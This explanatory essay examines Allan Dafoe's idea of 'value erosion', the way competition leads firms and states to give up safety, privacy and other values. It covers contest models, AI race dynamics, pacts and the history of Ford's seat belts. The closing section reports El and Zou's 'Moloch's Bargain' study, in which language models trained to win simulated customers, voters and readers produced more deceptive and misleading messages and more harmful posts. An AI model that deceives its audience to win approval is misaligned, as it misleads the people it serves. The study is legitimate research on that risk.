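# Value erosion: how competition can make people and institutions give up privacy, open markets, equality and other values

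## What value erosion means and where the idea comes from

Value erosion happens when competitors give up something people value because keeping it would put them at a disadvantage. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, used the term in his work on the risks of a race to build advanced artificial intelligence. A familiar worry is that people in a race skimp on safety. Dafoe extended it to other things people value that might hold a competitor back, such as privacy, open markets or a rough equality of incomes.

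A car crash offers a simple example of how competition can lead people to give up some safety. In early 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they did so because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The engineers may still have valued safety, but they gave some of it up when a good showing might decide whether their project survived.

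### From safety to any value

AI developers were already talking about the narrow form of this problem. Dafoe's early lecture slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, quote Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, warning in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners and safety suffers.

By August 2018 Dafoe had a broader version of the idea. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe 2018) listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: totalitarian governments that nobody can dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and "systematic value erosion from competition". He wrote that the last could happen even if the world escaped the other three. Each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing its final values and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth. Elsewhere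 in the agenda he wrote that racers have reason to trade away not only safety but also things such as transparency, accountability and democracy.

Dafoe (2020) made the general argument two years later in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He began with the trade-off between safety and performance, which in an intense race gives decision-makers a reason to skimp on safety. The same reasoning applies to other values, so "a tradeoff between any human value and competitive performance" should give decision-makers a reason to sacrifice that value. He suggested that global economic competition could already be eroding values such as non-monopolistic markets, privacy and relative equality. He also considered the much longer term, in which competition leads to the spread of "forms of life" (countries, companies and autonomous AIs) that lock in bad values.

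The generalisation holds only if keeping the value reduces performance, which may not be true for a carmaker whose customers pay extra for safe cars. The contest also has to be intense enough that a small gain in performance justifies a real sacrifice. Dafoe calls this competitive pressure, which roughly means how much a little more effort improves the chance of winning.

Where both conditions hold, though, it is easy to find cases that involve values other than safety. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him when discussing the risk of accidents. But many people also want a human being to make the decision to kill, even if a machine would make no mistakes, and Work's remark also describes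 the circumstances in which the United States would give that up.

Dafoe restated the idea in a chapter that he wrote in May 2022, *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*. It opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a 49-chapter survey of the field under the editorship of Bullock, Chen and colleagues. The mechanism is the same: wherever there is a trade-off between "something of value and performance in a high stakes contest", competitive pressure can lead decision-makers to sacrifice the value. Some of the wording is different:

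| | 2020 essay | 2022 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of values under pressure | non-monopolistic markets, privacy, relative equality | optimally competitive markets, privacy, relative equality |
| What spreads in the long run | "forms of life" (countries, companies, autonomous AIs) | "systems" (organizational types, countries, autonomous AIs) |
| What they lock in | "bad values" | "undesirable values" |

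The introduction to the same chapter gives another list, which keeps privacy and equality, adds sustainability and decentralised technological development, and omits competitive markets. All these lists are best read as suggestions. Dafoe wrote that the examples "could include" these values, gave no measurements of how much privacy or equality anyone has lost to competition, and said that the mechanisms need much more study.

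He also credited Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", Paul Christiano's 2019 account of "greedy patterns", and Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a competitive economy of machine minds.

### Why Dafoe calls it a structural risk

When Dafoe was developing the idea, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means a person uses the technology unethically, for example by faking a video to deceive voters. An accident means a system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. In both cases, somebody near the end of the chain of events could have prevented the harm with better motives, more caution or more skill.

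Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out a great deal, and proposed also looking at structure, meaning how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change what people do with the technology. They use the comparison of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set the snow moving. They also point to the European railways of 1914, which ran as their designers intended. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to bring on and widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Dafoe later added the combustion engine, which made possible suburban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, none of which is easy to blame on one negligent or malicious person.

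This suggests a rough test. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same after one person or organisation changed their behaviour. Value erosion is structural by this test, because a competitor who refuses to give up a value may lose to one who gives it up, and the value is then lost anyway.

Harms with structural causes are hard to separate from harms for which someone is to blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" suggests that the fault lay in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He contrasted this with the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which he would call accidents and for which people do blame Boeing. But Dafoe himself cites both Boeing and Uber as firms that commercial races appear to have led into excessive risks.

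Whittlestone and a co-author put it better in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, where they treat structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, the Uber crash can involve both bad incentives and some incompetence, and there is no sensible answer to what share of AI risk is structural. One reader of their post objected even to the word "accident", arguing that the engineers had surely realised the car would be less safe and had put looking good first. That seems right, and it applies to value erosion generally, because people who give something up to stay in a contest often know what they are giving up.

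The structural view changes where to look for a remedy. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can set rules and liability that bind all rivals at once, so that being careful no longer puts a firm at a disadvantage. No comparable authority exists over rival countries. Dafoe thinks global institutions could in principle fill this role, but he expects uncertainty, unequal interests, hard bargaining and, above all, great-power rivalry to make that difficult.

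The structural view also widens the range of AI futures worth worrying about. Much writing on extinction risk imagines a single machine far more intelligent than any human. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe asked readers to also consider a world with a great variety of AI systems, and to think of AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. He offered value erosion, which can happen without a machine taking over, as one of the dangers that are easier to see from these perspectives.

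### Three processes under one name

The phrase "value erosion" covers three processes that can occur separately. An everyday example helps distinguish them and introduces most of the vocabulary.

*Performance* is whatever raises an actor's chance of winning a given competition. For an army it might be speed, and for a shop it is takings. Suppose the shop owners on a street all like having Sundays off, but one starts opening on Sundays and draws customers from the rest. The owners now have a *collective action problem*, because they would all prefer that everyone closed on Sundays, but each earns more by opening, whatever the others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse AI companies in these terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and argue that competitive pressure can give companies a reason to invest less in responsible development than they would without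 competition.

Suppose one shop stays open until ten, and its neighbour responds by staying open until midnight. This is a *race to the bottom*, a sequence in which each rival lowers a standard because the others have lowered theirs or may do so. Delivery vans now keep the people upstairs awake. Their lost sleep is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Dafoe counted value erosion from AI competition as a negative externality too, since the harm could cross borders and reach later generations.

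So far the owners still want their Sundays off. They have kept their values but are acting against them, and "sacrifice" is a reasonable word for this. Of the three processes, only sacrifice appears in the wording of Dafoe's 2018 agenda, where each actor is torn between its final values and the need to compete. It is also the easiest form of value erosion to reverse. A by-law closing every shop on Sundays would give all the owners what they want, and they would probably vote for it.

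Suppose two of the owners refuse to open on Sundays and go bankrupt, and a chain that never closes takes over their premises. The shopkeepers on the street now care less, as a group, about keeping Sundays free, because some of those who cared have gone, even though nobody has changed their mind. This is *selection*, a change in a population that happens because some kinds of actor grow, survive or attract imitators more than others do. The by-law is now harder to pass because fewer of the people with a stake in it want it.

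Finally, if the landlord writes seven-day opening into every lease for the next ninety-nine years, the street reaches *lock-in*, a state in which values or institutions have become extremely hard to change for a very long time. An owner who wants to close on Sundays cannot do so, even if the chain leaves and the competition that led to Sunday opening has ended.

Dafoe's later statements move from sacrifice to selection and lock-in with only the words "in the long run" between them, but one does not automatically lead to the next. Rivals can all make the same sacrifice for decades without any of them going under, so no selection occurs. Selection can also reverse when conditions change and a different kind of actor starts to do well. Lock-in further requires something that protects the winner from new challengers, because a winner that still has to compete can lose. Evidence for one process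 is therefore weak evidence for the others. A company's internal emails may show that its managers regretted dropping a privacy rule, but they are little help in judging whether companies with such rules are dying out, let alone whether the loss is permanent.

Dafoe suggests that a gradual loss of values may be easier to notice and coordinate against than a sudden catastrophe. But he adds that, because the loss is gradual, people may not pay enough attention to it until it is too late.

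### Markets as cause and casualty

Dafoe's lists of values that competition can erode include competitive markets, which seems odd at first.

Competition at one level can reduce competition at another. Suppose a government lets its two national airlines merge so that the new company can take on a foreign giant. The country may now compete more strongly abroad, but passengers on domestic routes have lost their choice of airline. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which Dafoe cites, contained this kind of argument against breaking up Facebook. Competition between giant firms can have a similar effect without any government involvement. For example, two supermarket chains fighting over a region may buy up its independent grocers.

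Markets can also become less competitive for reasons that have nothing to do with sacrifice. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe named monopolistic markets and the loss of privacy as possible effects of AI, but they attributed both to the technology itself. AI may give large companies an advantage because its returns increase with scale, and it makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, another set of slides, included privacy, inequality and global oligopolies in a long list of political problems from AI. He noted that competition, especially over security between great powers, makes many of these problems worse, which is a weaker claim than saying that competition causes them. A rise in monopoly or a fall in privacy therefore counts as value erosion only if competition led someone to give up the value, or drove out someone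 who kept it.

Dafoe did not explain why "non-monopolistic markets" became "optimally competitive markets", but the new phrase is more defensible because more competitors are not always better. A town, for example, is better off with one sewer system than with five. People can still lose the level of competition that serves them best, but someone has to decide what that level is before the new phrase can be applied.

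The same difficulty arises with privacy. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) observe that most people would presumably give up some privacy for life-saving medical treatments, that groups and cultures will disagree about such trade-offs, and that there may be no clear way to settle these disagreements. A patient who lets researchers use her records because she wants a cure has made a trade, and it would be strange to call that erosion. Askell and colleagues offer a more workable standard when they compare what AI companies invest under competition with what they would invest without it. Applied to privacy, the test is whether people or companies gave up more than they would have chosen to without pressure from rivals.

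## How a contest turns a trade-off into a sacrifice

Suppose two companies make rival messaging apps, and only one will end up as the app everyone uses. Each could improve its chances by collecting more data about its users, though the owners of both would rather not. How much privacy they give up depends on how much the extra data improves their chances, and economists have a simple model for working this out.

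### Competitive pressure as a slope

Dafoe defines competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a company's chance of winning against its investment in winning, with its rival's investment held fixed. In a lottery the curve is flat because investing more makes no difference, so nobody has a reason to sacrifice anything. It is also flat for a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort would not change the result. The curve is steep when rivals are level and investment reliably improves performance.

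Extra capability brings a larger advantage with some technologies than with others. Dafoe notes that extra nuclear weapons lost most of their value once a country had enough to retaliate after a surprise attack. He gives this as the reason China kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. He thinks AI may have a "persistently steep strategic gradient", meaning that further gains in capability would keep bringing large advantages. In that case, the pressure to compete would not ease in the same way.

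Dafoe expects that when competitive pressure rises, some competitors will drop out because they can't keep up, and those who stay will invest more in winning and less in other things they value.

### A contest between two companies

Let V be the difference in value between winning and losing, and suppose it is 100 for each messaging company. V is small in a contest where the loser also does well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes this difference in its model and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so countries have little to gain from winning if W is small.

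The first company gives up an amount x1 of privacy and the second gives up x2. Both amounts are measured in the same units as the prize, so the owners mind giving up 10 units of privacy as much as losing 10 units of the prize. The first company wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2), so a company that gives up twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. The loser does not get its privacy back. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys models of this kind, which grew out of work by Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger on how people spend resources fighting over privileges such as monopoly rights.

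Suppose both companies start by giving up 5. If the first company gives up 6 instead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 54.5%, a gain worth 4.5 in return for giving up 1 more. Its best choice is to give up about 17.4. The second company's best reply to that is about 24.3, and the first company's best reply to 24.3 is about 25. The process stops when both give up 25, because giving up 1 more would then raise a company's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth only the 1 it gave up. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

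The first company chooses x1 to maximise V·x1/(x1 + x2) − x1. It stops when an extra unit of sacrifice adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1. Since the companies are identical, both sacrifice the same amount x, so V/(4x) = 1 and each gives up V/4. Together they lose half the value of the prize. Dafoe cites this 50% figure for two-player contests and asks, "So the glass is half full?" Each company still wins half the time, as it would if both had given up the same tiny amount.

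Competition can do harm even when it doesn't hurt outsiders. Here each company bears the full loss from its own sacrifice, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. According to Dafoe, this happens because anything one rival does to improve its chances reduces the other's, so both invest too much in winning.

The result is much worse when outsiders bear most of the harm. In Corchón's formula, competitors give up less of something the more its loss hurts them. If the owners feel only a tenth of the harm to their users, each company gives up ten times as much privacy, and the total harm is 500 in a contest for a prize worth 100. But outsiders can also gain. Corchón separates fights over monopoly rights, which produce nothing useful, from contests such as research and development, which a government might want to subsidise. The rivals lose half the value of the prize, but whether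 society loses too depends on what their efforts produce.

### Leads and extra rivals

Both companies give up less when one has a lead. Suppose the first company has better engineers, so that each unit it gives up counts *a* times as much as one of its rival's. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) calls this kind of advantage "strength". Each company gives up aV/(1 + a)², which is 0.25V when they are evenly matched (a = 1) but only 0.09V when a = 9 and the leader wins 90% of the time. The leader and the laggard give up the same amount because the lead makes extra effort less useful to both of them.

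With n equal rivals, each gives up V(n − 1)/n², and the total loss is V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100:

| Contest | Each gives up | Total given up | Each expects to gain, after the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Two rivals, a = 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 for the leader, 1 for the laggard |
| Three equal rivals | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| Ten equal rivals | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each of the ten rivals gives up less than either of two equal rivals would, but together the ten give up nearly as much as the prize is worth.

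To show both of Dafoe's effects, we need to vary how steep the contest is. Corchón describes a version of the model that raises each sacrifice to a power ε before comparing them. When ε is 0, the contest is a lottery, and when ε is 1, it is the contest above. When ε is ½, a company must quadruple its sacrifice to double its weight. Suppose five companies compete for the prize of 100 and each must also pay 5 to take part. With ε at ½, each gives up 8 and comes out 7 ahead on average. If ε rises to 1, each gives up 16, which leaves an expected gain of 4, less than the entry cost. One company leaves, and the other four give up 18.75 each.

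Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a similar dial to set how much a lead improves an AI company's chances of winning. In the model, three labs compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. When a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, each lab spends half its computing power on making its models more capable. With the dial at half that setting, the share falls to 8%. At zero, where being first brings no advantage, it falls to a third of one percent. These calculations are illustrative and depend heavily on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but they show how much of the racing can come from the advantage of a lead alone.

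Sharing the risk also changes the effect of adding rivals. In the standard contest, each rival gives up less as the number grows beyond two. In Gan's main model, each lab races harder, because each of N labs takes into account only 1/N of the risk it creates. The share of computing power used to build more capable AI rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four, the most the model allows. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

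*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Once the number of firms in the model passes a critical point, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. In the standard contest, by contrast, every rival expects at least a small gain. Racing despite an expected loss can make sense if a firm that stops would still be exposed to the danger from a rival that continues.

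### Why a pact is worth having and hard to keep

The two messaging companies would both gain from agreeing to hold back. If each stops at V/8, or 12.5, it still wins half the time and expects to gain 37.5 instead of 25.

But if one company breaks the agreement while its rival stays at 12.5, its best choice is to give up about 22.9. This raises its chance of winning to about 65% and its expected gain to 41.8. The company that kept the agreement expects to gain only 22.9, less than it would have with no agreement. Each company therefore has a reason to break the agreement, whether or not it trusts the other to keep it.

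Repeated contests make a pact easier to keep. A company that breaks this pact gains about 4.3 the first time, but if its rival then abandons the pact for good, it loses 12.5 in every later contest. The pact can therefore hold if both companies care about the next contest at least about a quarter as much as the present one. If a breach goes unnoticed for five contests, they have to care about each contest at least 76% as much as the one before it. A pact is hardest to keep when the contest happens only once or when cheating goes undetected for long.

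In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes such coordination hard. In their model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

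What happens then depends on how quickly the firms notice each other's decisions and how much they trust each other. If each sees at once when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a definite limit. If they notice too slowly, both may keep going until disaster, since neither expects the other to respond in time. The same can happen if each thinks the other is probably the type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

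*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second, more hopeful model. Firms can slow down and speed up again, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low enough, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both possible. At high levels, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, even without a regulator, because a firm that sped up would put its own future profits at risk. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems, because one firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

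This kind of self-restraint is much less likely to protect values such as privacy. A messaging company that collects too much data does not usually cause a disaster that destroys both it and its rival, so it has less reason to stop.

If only one competitor holds back, the benefits are smaller than if all of them do. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from a rule that binds all three.

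An agreement can also protect one thing while leaving the contest just as intense. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. In Gan's model, even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the labs would put all the rest into more capable systems. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if a rule also limited their speed. The model leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers, which probably exaggerates this response, but it illustrates how rivals can shift the sacrifice to something the rule does not cover.

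Any agreement also needs a way to check that the parties are keeping it. Dafoe points to a familiar problem in arms control, where inspectors must see enough to reassure the other side but not so much that they expose the inspected country to attack. He suggests that independent organisations could help.

### When the higher bidder always wins

In the contest between the messaging companies, giving up more improves a company's odds but never guarantees victory. An all-pay auction is harsher because the highest bidder wins and even the losers pay their bids.

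Dafoe uses this auction and the closely related war of attrition, in which losses mount until one side gives in, to think about how much risk great powers might accept in a race for AI. He writes that in a typical result for two players, each gives up on average a third of what the prize is worth to them. Suppose a leader thinks that winning would be as big an improvement on the present as the present is on nuclear war. On Dafoe's reckoning, that leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war in the race.

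The one-third figure depends on assumptions that Levin sets out in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*. There are two bidders, and neither minds risk for its own sake. Each knows its own valuation of the prize but not the other's, and each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder who values the prize at v then bids v²/2. The average bid is 1/6, which is one-third of the average valuation of 1/2.

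The 33% figure is an average across bidders. Someone who values the prize at 0.5 bids 0.125, a quarter of its value to them, while someone who values it at 1 bids half. A leader who sees the stakes as existential is presumably near the top of the range, so 33% may be too low for the case Dafoe describes.

The outcome is worse if both bidders value the prize equally and know it. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, point out that a rival could then beat any predictable bid by a tiny amount, so the bidders have to choose at random. With two bidders, every bid from 0 to the prize's value, V, is equally likely. Each gives up V/2 on average, so together they expect to give up as much as the prize is worth. In half of these auctions, the two bids add up to more than V.

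Adding more bidders does not change the expected total of their bids. Some may stay out, but those who take part still together use up the whole value of the prize on average. The loss is smaller if bidders dislike risk or if there is a minimum bid. In Levin's version, bidders keep some profit because they are uncertain how much the other side wants the prize.

### What the models leave out

These calculations mostly assume that competitors understand the game and judge each other correctly. Dafoe thinks a real geopolitical race could be much worse. He repeats an economists' joke that a quick way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, because some people won't see that they should stay out and will then keep raising their bids. National leaders may be facing this kind of contest for the first time, and the risks are too new for anyone to estimate well. Leaders may also be overconfident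 or care about winning for its own sake. If their honour or hold on power is at stake, backing down can hurt them far more than losing the prize itself.

Laboratory experiments support some of this. In a short review of contest experiments, Sheremeta reports that most of the predicted patterns appear, including the tendency of weaker rivals to become discouraged, but that people often bid more than the models predict.

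In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had chosen it.

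Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, and being ahead seemed to make them more careful. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the result was not significant in every version of it, so it needs another test. It does not necessarily contradict the discouragement effect, since a player who is only slightly behind can still catch up.

Rivals also cannot match each other's restraint if they cannot see it. Even when they can see what the others are doing, they may disagree about whether it is dangerous. Dafoe suggests that organisations may come to see their own AI work as safer than everyone else's. Each then thinks its rivals are reckless and takes more risks in response.

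The models also treat every unit of x as a pure sacrifice, although some values help competitors win, as safety does for a carmaker whose customers pay extra for it. Dafoe suggests thinking of "safety" in these models as the safety that remains after subtracting the part that improves performance. The same should apply to privacy or equality, where competition puts pressure only on the part that does not help competitors win.

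Finally, the prize may be smaller than competitors think. Contributors to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often helps rivals catch up. If so, a lead is worth less and the slope is flatter. In an extreme case of Gan's model, every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, so no lab can get ahead and all of them slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. But companies and governments act on what they believe at the time, so if they think a small lead will be decisive, they may give up a great deal to get it, even if it turns out to be worth little.

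## When buyers protect a value and when they do not

In many markets customers decide which firms win, and they often want the things that Dafoe expects competition to erode. A reader made this objection in the comments on his 2020 essay, on a page of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Parents pay extra for safe baby products and drivers for safe cars, and manufacturers advertise their products' safety. The reader argued that where competition does reduce safety, this is usually because customers think a little more of it isn't worth the price. The reader also thought privacy was a poor example, since governments had done much of the damage and consumers had traded away the rest for better or cheaper services.

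The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, but attributed this to externalities, since an unsafe AI endangers people who neither built nor bought it. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the reader wrote, "AI safety would not be a big problem."

Dafoe replied that he and the reader were using "safety" in two senses. He meant the safety of the developer, and maybe of the world, while the reader meant the safety of a customer choosing a product. In the same reply, he suggested counting only the safety that does not help a competitor win. He also denied that the harm has to fall on outsiders, since rivals can waste their own resources.

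Each view is right about a different kind of contest. When a shop wins a customer from its neighbour, the neighbour loses a sale but the customer gets something she prefers, so the shop's effort is not wasted. When two governments race to build a weapon, there is no customer to benefit. AI companies compete for customers and also race to reach a powerful technology first, and customers have much less influence over the race than over the products.

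Dafoe's reply has a drawback, because if "safety" means only the safety that helps nobody win, competition puts pressure on it almost by definition. How much that matters depends on how much safety is of that kind, which in a market depends on the buyers.

### What buyers need

Suppose a company makes a profit of £10 on each kettle. Every kettle has a cut-off switch that prevents a fire if it boils dry, and leaving out the switch would save £6. If the company quietly leaves it out and keeps the price the same, it makes £16 a kettle, but a share f of its customers may go to a rival that still fits the switch. The company gains if (1 − f) × 16 is more than 10, so it will keep the switch only if more than 37.5% of its customers would leave. In general, if the profit per sale is m and the saving is s, the company keeps the switch when f is greater than s/(m + s).

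A customer has a reason to leave only if she cares about the switch, can tell whether a kettle has one, can buy a different kettle, and will bear the consequences herself if hers catches fire. If each condition holds for 80% of customers, independently of the others, all four hold for about 41%, which is just enough for the company to keep the switch. If each holds for 70%, only 24% would leave, and the company drops it. A value can therefore disappear from a market even when most customers care about it and most could buy a different product.

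The problem depends on which condition is missing. Some customers don't care about the switch because they underestimate the risk of fire, and better information might change their minds. Others never forget to fill the kettle and would rather have the £6, so no value has eroded if the company passes the saving on to them.

If customers care but can't see inside the base, any company can print "fire-safe" on the box, and customers can't tell which companies really spent the £6. Air travel has a similar problem. Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, yet airlines rarely mention how their safety record compares with their rivals'. Statistical studies usually can't tell the records of similar airlines apart, so passengers have little basis for choosing the safest one. This doesn't mean that rivalry has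 made flying dangerous, because the records would also look alike if airlines had all matched one another's precautions or regulators had held them all to the same standard.

Customers who can see the problem may have no alternative, perhaps because the only shop in town stocks one brand. A second shop would help them, because the trouble is too little competition. But suppose the buyer is a landlord who lives elsewhere and wants the cheapest kettle for his tenants. The tenants bear the risk of fire, so a second shop would not help, and more competition for the landlord's business may make the kettles worse. This is the externality Dafoe's critic had in mind.

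Fierce price competition gives customers more places to go, but it also cuts profits, so a company has less to lose when a customer leaves. If the profit on a kettle falls to £2 and leaving out the switch still saves £6, the company gains by keeping the switch only if more than 75% of customers would leave without it. This calculation ignores the damage a fire would do to the company's reputation, which may be why many real companies keep the switch.

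### Ford's seat belts

Another reader of Dafoe's essay pointed out that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard. Someone replied that customers hadn't wanted them, and noted that only 2% of Ford buyers had taken a $27 seat-belt option.

That figure is probably too low. In 1955 Ford began advertising the safety features of its 1956 cars. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reviewed the results. Ford reported that one in seven buyers ordered belts, and another count gives 11.2%. By comparison, only 4% of customers had ordered power steering in its first year. Part of the gap may come from what the $27 covered. According to the price list in *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, it bought a package of two front belts, a padded dashboard and padded sun visors. Belts alone cost $5 each, so a count of packages would miss anyone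 who ordered only belts.

Ford also ran short of belts. Robert McNamara, then a Ford vice-president, told Congress that the company had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying 50 a month.

Ford stopped advertising safety within months, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. Ronan disagrees. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but sales across the industry fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of the market rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Some of Ronan's evidence is not neutral, because it comes from Ford's press office and from Ralph Nader, a fierce critic of the car industry. But the sales figures make it hard to argue that advertising safety caused Ford's poor year.

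Competition between carmakers seems to have helped the adoption of seat belts at first. General Motors had said it would not offer belts, but it was offering them as an option by late autumn 1955, when Ford was advertising them. According to Nader, whose account Ronan repeats, GM executives then pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes was bad for the whole industry. If so, GM set back the adoption of belts by persuading Ford to compete less.

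Buyers were also badly informed. Many believed they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, when this more than doubled their risk of significant injury. Others worried about being stuck in a burning or sinking car, though fires and submersions each occurred in well under 1% of accidents that injured someone. People who wanted seat belts couldn't easily tell good ones from bad. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956 and judged 26 unacceptable, including some that carmakers were selling as options.

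Dafoe's critic still has a strong point, because many people did not wear seat belts even when their cars had them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. All cars sold in the United States had to have belts from the 1968 model year, according to *Buckling Up*, an account of seat belts by The Henry Ford museum. Yet according to AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline*, only 11% to 14% of people wore them in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the biggest increase came between 1984 and 1987, when 29 states made wearing them compulsory. Putting on a belt took only a couple of seconds by then, so it is hard to blame competition between carmakers for so many people choosing not to wear one.

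### Honesty and "Moloch's Bargain"

Honesty is a harder test than seat belts, because a customer who believes a lie doesn't know that there is anything to object to.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how learning to win over an audience affects language models' honesty. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that leads everyone to sacrifice what they care about. El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They instructed each model to be truthful and had it write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

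A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 invented people with different life stories. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages. The simulated customers, voters or readers commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the one most of them chose. In a second version of the training, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. They trained on 1,024 items for each job, then compared the trained model with the original on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims.

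These results are for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Job and model | Gain, in percentage points | Share of messages with deception or disinformation, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
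| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

The simpler training gave broadly similar results. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, and so did posts that encouraged harmful behaviour. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. Their headline election figures also come from different models.

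The percentage increases look large partly because the starting rates were so low. The biggest increase, for Qwen on social media, was from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the falsehoods were also minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78.

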